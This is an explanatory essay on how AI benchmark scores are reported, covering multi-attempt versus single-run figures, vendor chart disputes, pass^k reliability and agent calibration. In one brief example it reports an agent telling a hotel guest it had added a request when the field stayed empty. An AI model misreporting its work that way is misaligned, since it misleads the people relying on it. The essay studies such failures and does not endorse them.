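| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% | 80.2% | Visible tests, then scoring model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 82.0% | Visible tests, then scoring model |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 38.6% | 44.4% | Merged by agents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% | 34.8% | Parallel reasoning, merged |
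| GPT-5.2 Thinking and Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 54.2% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% | None: any success in four counts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% | None: any success in four counts |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The GPT-5.2 pair comes from the newsletter article *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*. In the rows with two model names, the versions sold may differ in more than the number of attempts, so the gap doesn't reliably measure what parallel work adds.

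The gains for software repair are all between 5 and 8 points. They are larger on AIME, where answers are easy to compare and a strong model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The SRE-Bench gains aren't comparable with the others because the higher figures are pass@4.

### The Grok 3 chart

The best-known dispute over these procedures began in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3, calling it the smartest AI in the world. Its chart of 2025 AIME scores showed two versions of Grok 3 above every rival, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting. Each Grok bar had a lighter section at the top representing cons@64, but OpenAI's bar did not.

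OpenAI employees objected publicly that the comparison left out o3-mini's own cons@64 score. Grok 3 scored 93.3% with 64 votes, about 7 points above o3-mini's single-attempt score of 86.5%. With only one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, about 9 points below o3-mini.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published charts with the same kind of shading. OpenAI's o1 announcement did use solid bars for single attempts and shaded bars for majority votes over 64 attempts. But it compared only OpenAI's own models and showed both bars for each, while xAI's chart did not show both for every model, which made its comparison unfair. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, separately complained that neither company's chart showed what each score had cost to obtain.

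A month later, Google avoided the problem simply by putting "single attempt" and "multiple attempts" scores on separate lines in its table for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single-attempt line listed Grok 3 at 77.3%, Gemini at 86.7% and o3-mini at 86.5%, while Grok 3's 93.3% appeared on the multiple-attempts line. Google's notes defined a single attempt as one with no majority voting or parallel computation. In June 2025, Google used the same two lines to report its own model's scores on SWE-bench Verified, which were 59.6% for a single attempt and 67.2% for multiple attempts.

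### Which attempts count in the 2026 launches

The recent announcements include proper single-run averages. According to the reference site Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, scored 95.5%. Averaging five trials reduces the run-to-run standard deviation to less than half a point, which still isn't precise enough to really separate the two models.

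Outside testers sometimes label their figures better than the developers do. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) labels Fable 5's score on a software engineering benchmark "Pass@1" and gives it with a margin of error, as 65.5% ± 6.2%. The lead over Opus 4.8, at 45.3% ± 6.3%, is well outside those margins. The next three models, at 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, are too close to rank.

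The GPT-6 Astra post from September 2026 mixes single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores in one table. In the cybersecurity section, SRE-Bench is reported well, with the single-attempt score of 88.0% in the table and the four-attempt score in the text. But the table's first row there lists ExploitBench at 100.0%, a score that allows five attempts at each vulnerability, without a footnote saying so. Someone reading only the table would think the two scores were calculated the same way.

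<br>

Below the tables in its post, OpenAI says that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons within one run. Reporting the best setting gives the developer extra attempts at the benchmark, though the model gets no extra attempts at a task. If five effort settings were equally good, and each score had the 1.5-point standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found typical on SWE-bench Verified, the highest of the five would on average be 1.7 points above the true value. The bias is smaller when one setting is clearly the best. It hardly matters for a 20-point lead, but it does matter for the several leads of a point or two in OpenAI's coding table.

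A customer also has to find out which effort setting produced the highest score, and higher effort doesn't always give a better result. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) cites FrontierCode, a test of whether a patch is good enough for a real project to accept. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort, for $14.19 per task. At the highest effort it scored 45.7%, for $44.70 per task, about three times the price.

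### Rival bars, different procedures

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and one of its two new models led on 13 of the 15 rows of scores in its comparison chart. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, looked at how the rival models had been run. Fable scored 49.1% on FrontierCode and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, but Carbon ran at medium effort. Only a test could show whether more effort would have closed the gap, since Fable's own score dropped at its top effort setting. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the laboratories had used different tasks, according to Anthropic's system card.

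Effort is not the only setting that varies, and the scaffold, which companies often call a harness, can matter far more. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, while its predecessor Sol is listed in the table at 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. A commenter on Hacker News objected that, according to the scorecard, Sol would reach roughly 30% in that harness. If the estimate is right, Astra's lead is about 70 points instead of 92. Astra would still be far ahead, but Sol would look much less weak than it does in the table.

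The rest of the OpenAI footnotes are full of smaller adjustments, and they don't all favour OpenAI:

- On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Astra and Sol ran without the usual six-hour limit. The Fable scores on that row come from Mythos.
- On a set of recent Chrome vulnerabilities, a limit of 300 turns held Sol to 5.5%. At similar settings with fewer limits in the way, it scored 11.5%.
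- On BenchCAD, a design test, the Claude scores come from a version of the test that Anthropic had modified in three ways.
- On FrontierCode, Astra received an instruction to avoid needless test files and follow the project's conventions, much like the one it has in OpenAI's coding product.

OpenAI deserves credit for printing all this. It also means that many of the rows don't compare models under one procedure.

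The same model can have two scores on the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench-Science asks agents to carry out scientific investigations at a computer's command line. The software company Vellum reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's set-up, while OpenAI's table gives it 21.4%. The standard error is between 3.5 and 4.5 points per model, so chance alone could explain that difference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beat GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark by 9 points. If both scores had errors of that size and were independent, 9 points would be between 1.4 and 1.8 standard errors of the difference. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because the models face the same tasks, so an improvement is likely but not certain.

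Some reported scores leave out tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2. It noted that Fable's leaderboard result excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model had taken over. This happens when one of Fable's safety filters triggers and a different Claude model takes over the task. The fallback can lower a score. R&D World (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 reached 88.0%, while Fable 5, which has the same weights plus the fallback, reached 84.3%. The GPT-5.5 score listed beside them, 83.4%, is marked as coming from OpenAI's own command-line tool.

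The fallback is part of the product Fable customers buy, but leaving out those nine tasks treats Fable as if it were never interrupted. If Fable would have done worse on them, as the Terminal-Bench gap suggests, omitting them understates OpenAI's lead.

Companies also advertise single achievements at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices. These are real successes, and the formalised proof is very impressive, but a customer can't tell from them how often a comparable project would fail.

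### Is a multi-attempt score ever a fair single-run score?

The companies can reasonably defend counting parallel attempts as a single run, because a person who asks Grok 4 Heavy a question sends one request, pays one bill and gets one answer. The customer has no more reason to care how many copies of the model were used than how many draft ideas a model considers while it reasons. If a run means everything between the request and the result, Heavy's 44.4% is an ordinary pass@1 for the product.

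That argument works only if the product runs the same procedure as the test. It applies to Heavy, but not to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3%, which came from a procedure that customers couldn't buy, or to the gold medal won by a Deep Think system that Google didn't include in its subscription. The Astra figures are somewhere in between, since OpenAI says it tested the GPT models in its research environment or through its developer interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

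The objection to comparing scores with rivals' still applies when customers can buy the version tested. Comparing Heavy with a rival's ordinary model shows a buyer which product gives more correct answers, which is useful to know. It doesn't show which company has the better model, because the rival could add parallel attempts too. xAI's Grok 3 chart supported neither comparison. xAI used it to make a claim about the smartest AI, but the chart relied on 64 votes per question, which ordinary users didn't get.

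An outside tester can remove part of the problem by running every model itself. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 at their top effort settings. OpenAI's announcement had led with tests on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Both can be true, because the index averages many tests and OpenAI chose which tests to highlight.

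Unequal procedures do little harm to a buyer as long as each score is published with its price. Franzen picks out the comparison that a software team could use most directly. Fable 5.2 at high effort averaged $6.72 per FrontierCode task, while Opus 5.5 at maximum effort averaged $12.82 for nearly the same score, although Opus costs half as much per token. Published prices would also show how expensive a large number of hidden attempts is. Choosing the best of 64 attempts at the setting that earned Fable its 49.1% would cost about $908 per task, not counting the cost of scoring the attempts.

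## Pass^k: success on every one of k attempts

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that an agent completes the same task on all of k runs, averaged over tasks. It is relevant to customer service, where an agent usually gets only one attempt with each customer and has to solve the same problem for different customers. Pass^k equals pass@1 at k = 1 and never rises as k grows, whereas pass@k never falls.

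### Counting the runs

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the benchmark that includes the basic economy flight change. τ-bench suits the measure because its simulated customer words the same problem differently in every run, so eight runs of a task resemble eight customers with the same problem.

If c of n runs at a task succeed, the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes is

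$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimate is zero for a task with fewer than k successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. In the table of agent A's five runs, one task has five successes, two have four, four have three, two have two and one has one. The pass^2 estimates for these groups are 100%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. The average over all ten tasks is 36%, which happens to equal the true value, 0.6².

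As with pass@k, plugging c/n into the formula gives a biased estimate, but the bias is now upward. Squaring each task's share of successes in the same table gives an average of 40.8%. The error is much larger at k = 5, where this method gives 19.9%, although agent A's true pass^5 is only 0.6⁵, or 8%. Agent B's pass^5 is 60%, because it completes the same six tasks every time. Agent B therefore ranks higher on pass^5, although agent A led on pass@5 by 99% to 60%.

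In the first results, GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run but only about 25% on all eight runs.

### Why 70% on one run doesn't mean 34% on three

People often estimate the chance of success on every one of several runs by raising a benchmark score to a power, so that 70% on one run becomes 0.7³, or 34%, on three. This is correct for a single task, or for a benchmark on which every task has the same success rate. If the rates vary between tasks, the calculation underestimates pass^3.

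To see why, let m be the average of the per-task success rates. For any task with success rate p,

$$p^k-m^k-k\,m^{k-1}(p-m)=(p-m)\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}p^{\,j}\,m^{\,k-1-j}-k\,m^{k-1}\right]$$

If p is above m, each of the k terms in the sum is at least m^(k−1), so the bracket is zero or more. If p is below m, the bracket is zero or less. Either way the product on the right can't be negative, and so

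$$p^k\;\ge\;m^k+k\,m^{k-1}(p-m)$$

Averaging both sides over all tasks leaves the average of p^k on the left and m^k on the right, because the differences p − m average to zero. For k of 2 or more, the two are equal only if every task has the same success rate.

Pass^k also can't exceed pass@1, because p^k is never larger than p. An agent that averages 70% could therefore have a pass^3 anywhere from 34% to 70%, with agents like A at the bottom of the range and agents like B at the top.

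Real agents fall well within that range. The code repository for *tau-bench*, a benchmark maintained by the customer-service AI company Sierra, lists early results for the retail tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) scored 69.2% on one run. The shortcut of cubing that rate would give 33% for success on all three of three runs, but the measured figure was 50.9%.

The same list shows how much GPT-4o's success rate varied from task to task. The variance of the success rates across tasks equals pass^2 minus the square of pass@1. GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 60.4% and a pass^2 of 49.1%, so its variance was 0.126. With the same average success rate, an agent like A would have a variance of zero and one like B would have 0.239, so GPT-4o was about halfway between them.

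Dividing pass^2 by pass^1 gives the chance that an agent will repeat a success on the same task. For GPT-4o on a randomly chosen retail task, that chance was 49.1/60.4, or 81%. After three successes in a row, the chance of a fourth was 89%. The chance rose because the tasks GPT-4o completed three times were mostly easy ones, not because it learned between attempts.

The shortcut is correct when an agent is given three *different* tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, because the chance that all three succeed is m³. For agent B, that's 22%, compared with 60% for one random task repeated three times. So "70% means 34%" is a fair warning about a list of varied jobs, but it misdescribes how consistently an agent repeats one job.

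### What happened to τ-bench

The benchmark has had two successors. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through some of the steps. In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds voice conversations and τ-Knowledge, a set of tasks in which the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents.

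The older tasks have become much easier for current models. Sierra says the leading models routinely exceed 80% on one run in the airline, retail and telecom domains. On the harder τ-Knowledge tasks, the best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% on one run and 9.3% on all four runs. Giving the agent the right documents raised the best single-run score to only about 40%, so finding the rules was just part of the problem. By May 2026, according to ZenML, which keeps a database of AI deployments, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% on one run and 20.6% on all four.

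Sierra still reports pass^k, but other sites that list τ-bench results tend to leave it out. Steel.dev, a third-party tracker, lists one τ-bench score per model, and the entries that name their measure use pass^1. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard ranks agents by accuracy.

Some newer competitions rank entries by pass^k. CAR-bench uses pass^3 and lists pass@1 beside it, and the choice of metric changes the order. Among its baseline models, GPT-5.2 had the highest pass@1, at 68%, but came third on pass^3, at 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on pass@1 and 58% on pass^3.

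### Twenty runs at 507 business tasks

Three or four runs can't show much about a task that an agent fails one time in ten. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. They built Thinkingbox, a test environment from Microsoft, for tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Much as in τ-bench, the tasks have a simulated customer, a written policy and a check of the final records.

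Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of the failures this catches. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

GPT-5.4 completed 65.4% of the 507 tasks on an average run. It completed 128 tasks (25.2%) on all 20 runs and 45 on none. Raising the average success rate to the 20th power would have given an estimate of 0.02% for all 20 runs, which is less than one task.

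Sorting the tasks by outcome separates models that look alike on average:

| Model | Average run | Tasks never completed | Tasks completed on some runs | Tasks completed on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

Among real models, GPT-6 Astra is about as close as any to agent B, and Kimi-K3 to agent A. Their averages differ by one point. Kimi completed all but 31 tasks at least once, the best result of any model, but its outcome varied between attempts on four tasks in five. Astra completed 231 tasks on every attempt and 147 on none.

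Those counts are more reliable than Li and colleagues' pass^20 column, which lists GPT-5.4 at 30.6% instead of 25.2%. They chose the plug-in formula, (c/n)^k, because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with even one failure in 20 and so barely distinguishes the weaker models. But under their formula, a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still scores 0.36, although the agent failed once. Claude Opus 5's figure, 47.5%, equals the exact share of the 241 tasks that it completed on all 20 attempts, so the column seems to mix the two methods. Microsoft's post uses the exact share for GPT-5.4.

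To get nearer to GPT-5.4's pass@20 of 91% by retrying failed runs, a company would first have to notice that they had failed. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool call hadn't returned an explicit error either, so a company that watched only for crashes and error messages would miss most of these failures.

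The study's limits could make its scores too high or too low. On 477 of the tasks, the checker doesn't assess what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. The commercial models ran at medium reasoning effort with at most 4,096 tokens per response, and some might do better with more reasoning or longer responses. Li and colleagues also don't present the tasks as a representative sample of office work.

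### Desktops and failing tools

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer through its screen, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. One agent, built on GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten.

Most of the experiments used three runs and tested possible sources of the inconsistency. Randomness in choosing tokens explained less of it than one might expect. When three smaller models ran at temperature 0, with software that removes the batching effects Thinking Machines Lab described, pass^3 rose by about 5 points for two and fell by about 6 for the third. Every model still did clearly worse on three runs than on one. Cosmetic changes to the desktop that did not affect the task lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

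The agents' choice of plan also mattered. When the researchers wrote a plan based on an agent's earlier runs and refined it once, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% on tasks with clearer instructions, but Claude did slightly worse. Writing the plan also required knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, and users often don't know that.

The shortcut also fails for Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 70.2%, almost exactly the figure in the popular example, but had a pass^3 of 61.2% rather than 34%.

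| Benchmark and model | k | One run | One-run score to the power k | All k runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o | 4 | 60.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| τ-bench retail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 69.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |
| τ-Knowledge, GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25.5% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| τ-Knowledge, GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | 2.0% | 20.6% |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 67% | 30% | 58% |
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
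| OSWorld, GPT-5 | 3 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| OSWorld, Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's tools malfunction in *Claw-Eval*. The benchmark's 300 tasks include office workflows, questions about videos and documents, and consultations with a simulated client. They ran each task three times at temperature 0 and counted a run as passed if it scored above 0.75 on a detailed marking scheme. Any forbidden action reduced the score to zero.

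On the 199 tasks that all 14 models attempted, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for the best pass@3, at 82.9%. On pass^3, Sonnet scored 67.8% and Gemini 57.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%, though its pass@3 was slightly lower than theirs.

Ye and colleagues then made tool calls fail at random for three of the models, with server errors, refusals for too many requests, or delays of a few seconds. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Opus 4.6 held up best, with a pass^3 of 56.5% at the highest failure rate. Recovering from errors is part of the score, so the scoring rule may account for some of that drop. Even so, a company with unreliable internal systems would not see the problem in pass@3.

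### Which k?

These studies use k = 3, 4, 8, 10 and 20, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these values. A larger k lowers the score of any agent that succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others, so pass^k figures from different benchmarks aren't comparable unless k is the same. Changing k can also change which agent scores higher. On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 leads Astra by 7 points at k = 1 but trails it by 20 points at k = 20.

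For a particular user, though, k can have a plain meaning. If an agent will process the same payroll every month, pass^12 is the chance of a year without a failure. A benchmark's publisher doesn't know how each user will use the agent, but it doesn't have to choose k if it publishes the number of successes for each task. Readers can then calculate pass^k for any k up to the number of runs. Complete recordings of the runs are even more useful than these counts, and entries on Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard* link to them.

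Publishing the counts isn't enough to establish very high reliability. An agent that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If an agent will perform a task thousands of times, 20 runs provide only initial evidence of its reliability.

The expected number of failures comes from pass@1, not pass^k. If 1,000 customers bring requests spread evenly over the ten invented tasks, agents A and B will each fail about 400 of them. Pass^5 adds that A's failures can affect any customer, while B's affect only customers with four particular problems.

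### Ability and consistency in one number

An agent's pass^k score rises when it solves more tasks or solves them more consistently, and a single figure can't show which of these changed. Pass^k can also rank an agent above one that most people would rather use. For example, an agent that completes each task on 95% of attempts has a pass^20 score of 36%, while an agent that always completes 40% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 40%.

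Pass^k can be defended on the grounds that a user who delegates work wants an agent that is both capable and consistent. A measure of consistency alone would give a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. A user who needs 20 successes out of 20 on a task picked at random should even prefer the second agent, by a small margin. The problem arises when people treat pass^20 as a general grade.

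Reporting pass@1 next to pass^k mostly solves this. With 20 runs per task, pass^20 divided by pass@1 is the share of an agent's successful runs that came from tasks it never failed. That share is 78% for Astra, 71% for Claude Opus 5, 39% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Kimi-K3. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* goes further and scores consistency separately from accuracy.

Even together, the two figures can't show whether an update to an agent helps a given user. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that pass^k can hide changes on individual tasks, since gains on some cancel losses on others. So they also count how many tasks became fully dependable and how many stopped being so.

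### Faulty tasks

Nearly half of the original airline tasks in the best-known pass^k benchmark were defective. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that set lists problems in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions.

A wrong answer key makes a correct agent fail every time, which lowers pass@1, pass@k and pass^k alike. An ambiguous task lowers pass^k the most, because the agent may choose the expected reading on some runs and another sensible one on others. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the checker accepts its work on each of the 24 faulty tasks only half the time. Its pass@1 would be 76%, its pass^4 55% and its pass@4 97%. Retries would hide the faults almost completely, while pass^4 would make the agent look unreliable.

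Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state what the grading program would check, without giving away the solution. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. A good part of the agents' apparent inconsistency therefore came from unclear instructions. They argue that real requests are unclear too, and that a dependable agent should ask for clarification. That seems right for a product, but an OSWorld agent normally has nobody to ask, so the original scores partly reflect its luck in guessing what the grading program would check.

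The obvious remedy is to fix or remove the faulty tasks. Princeton uses only the 26 sound airline tasks for its main results, and Sierra built corrections from outside contributors into τ³-bench. Deleting tasks makes each remaining one count for more, and on a set of 26 each is worth almost 4 points. Repeated runs can also help find faults. A task that several strong agents pass on some runs and fail on others is worth rechecking.

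Errors in the test system can also lower pass^k, because one failed run is enough to fail a whole set of k attempts. Thinkingbox counts a run that ends in a system error as a failure. Li and colleagues audited 9,157 Thinkingbox conversations for another purpose, and 63 of them (0.7%) had ended in technical errors. If such errors struck all runs independently at that rate, a flawless agent would have a pass^20 of only 87%.

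The audit checked whether the simulated customer kept to the facts in its instructions, as it is supposed to. Two language models flagged at least one unsupported or contradictory statement in about 10% of the conversations, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. An invented detail can lead the agent to the wrong record in a run it would otherwise have completed correctly, and if this happens in even one of 20 runs, the task doesn't count toward the agent's pass^20.

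## What an average leaves out: which tasks fail and whether anyone can tell beforehand

Agents A and B both average 60%, but splitting the variance of their outcomes separates failures that depend on the task from failures that depend on chance. Each run scores 1 or 0, so if the average success rate is m, the variance of one run at a randomly chosen task is m(1 − m). For an agent that averages 60%, that is 0.24. It splits into two parts:

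$$m(1-m)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within tasks}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-m)^2}_{\text{between tasks}}$$

The within-task part equals m minus the average of p², and the between-task part equals the average of p² minus m², so they add up to m − m². Agent A has the same 60% chance on every task, so all of its 0.24 variance is within tasks. Agent B's variance is also 0.24, but all of it is between tasks because its result depends only on which task it gets.

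Rabanser and colleagues put the within-task part on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the result outcome consistency. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2p_i-1)^2=1-4\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)$$

Agent A scores 0.04, and agent B scores 1 despite its four hopeless tasks.

A high outcome consistency score doesn't prove that an agent's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task scores 0.81, although its failures fall on tasks at random. The share of the variance that lies between tasks, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is a better measure of concentration. It is 0 for this agent, as it is for agent A.

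### Correcting for few runs

The formula for outcome consistency gives too high a score when each task has only a few runs. For the table of agent A's five runs, it gives 0.23 instead of 0.04. With n runs per task, the estimate for a true score of C averages C + (1 − C)/n. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs and the uncorrected formula, so a true 0.5 would be reported as about 0.6. Comparisons between agents are less affected, because the scores of all agents with the same number of runs are raised by the same rule.

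*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bias by comparing pairs of runs at the same task. When each run is scored as a success or failure, the method takes the share of pairs with matching outcomes, doubles it and subtracts 1. The result is an unbiased estimate of outcome consistency. In agent A's table, 52% of pairs match, which gives the correct value of 0.04.

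### How real agents divide

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, on 45,769 software tasks, averaging 4.8 runs per task. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every run, 32.5% on none and 17.7% on some runs but not others. Its average success rate was 59.3%, close to that of the two invented agents and to GPT-4o's early result on τ-bench's retail tasks.

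| Agent | Average | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 60.4% | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Coder, software tasks | 59.3% | 0.198 | 0.043 | 0.83 |
| Agent B | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |

The Qwen3-Coder row includes a rough correction for the small number of runs. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for other coding agents. Across 147,002 runs by four pairings of model and scaffold, 71% to 82% of the variance lay between tasks.

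A 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success on average, but its chance can differ widely between tasks of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, reports this for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

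METR runs each task six times, which is too few to take "always" literally. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would still succeed in all six runs about 53% of the time. With more runs, some tasks would move from the thirds where the agent always succeeds or always fails into the third where results vary.

### What it is worth to know beforehand

An agent can be consistent without being predictable. Someone who brings agent B a new task has the same 60% chance of success as with agent A, unless they can recognise the tasks on which B fails.

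Suppose a user has ten tasks that would each take them 60 minutes. Checking one of the agent's results takes 10 minutes and reveals any failure, and the user then does the failed task themselves. With either agent, the user spends 100 minutes on checks and an average of 240 minutes on failed tasks, or 340 minutes in total. If the user knows beforehand which four tasks B will fail, they do those themselves and accept the other six results unchecked, which takes 240 minutes.

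Of the 100 minutes saved, 60 come from skipping checks on the six successes and 40 from recognising the four failures without checking them. A user who can spot the failures but still checks everything else needs 300 minutes.

Knowing in advance which tasks will fail is more useful when checks are slow. If each check took 40 minutes, checking everything would bring the total to 640 minutes, more than the 600 the user would need without an agent. If the user knew which tasks B would fail, the total would still be 240 minutes.

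Suppose an undetected failure takes 300 minutes to repair later, whereas one caught at once takes the usual 60. A 10-minute check then saves time on average if the chance of failure is above 10/240, or about 4%. So to skip the check, the user needs to identify tasks on which the agent succeeds at least 96% of the time.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a user who knows how reliable the AI is on each task can use it only where the expected benefit beats the alternative. On average, this can't be worse than using it everywhere, because the user avoids the expected losses and keeps the expected gains. This advantage depends on reliability differing between tasks. Agent A has a 60% success rate on every task, so its user gains nothing from knowing the per-task rates, and only a signal about the particular run could help.

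### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts of success can come from the agent, a monitoring program or a person. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often runs succeed, so that 80% of the runs given an 80% chance succeed. They discriminate if successful runs get higher forecasts than failed ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

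If agent B predicts a 60% chance of success on every task and succeeds on 60% of them, it is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, so the user still has to check all ten results.

If B forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of the six tasks it completes and 70% on each of the four it fails, it is badly overconfident, since its forecasts average 82% and it succeeds on only 60% of the tasks. But its AUROC is 1, because every task it completes has a higher forecast than every task it fails. Once the user has learned that a 70% forecast means failure, the ten tasks take 240 minutes.

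The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, combines both properties and can hide this difference. The useless forecasts score 0.24 and the overconfident ones 0.20 (lower is better), a small gap given that the overconfident ones save the user 100 minutes.

Real models can have the same problem as the B that always gives 60%. On some of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

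### Agents' forecasts of their own success

The simplest signal of whether an agent will fail a task is its own estimate of its chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before work began and again after seeing the finished patch.

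| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the run | AUROC before the run | AUROC after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three were far too confident, and seeing the patch didn't help them pick out the failures. It may even have made them worse at doing so, possibly because a plausible patch is reassuring, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before the run is 0.50 to 0.75.

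Overconfidence is easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts with a standard formula, which cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. The formula rescales the forecasts without changing their order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58 and the forecasts were still nearly useless for deciding which patches to check.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs worked somewhat better for two of the models. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though the increase could be due to chance, and the review cost more than twice as much.

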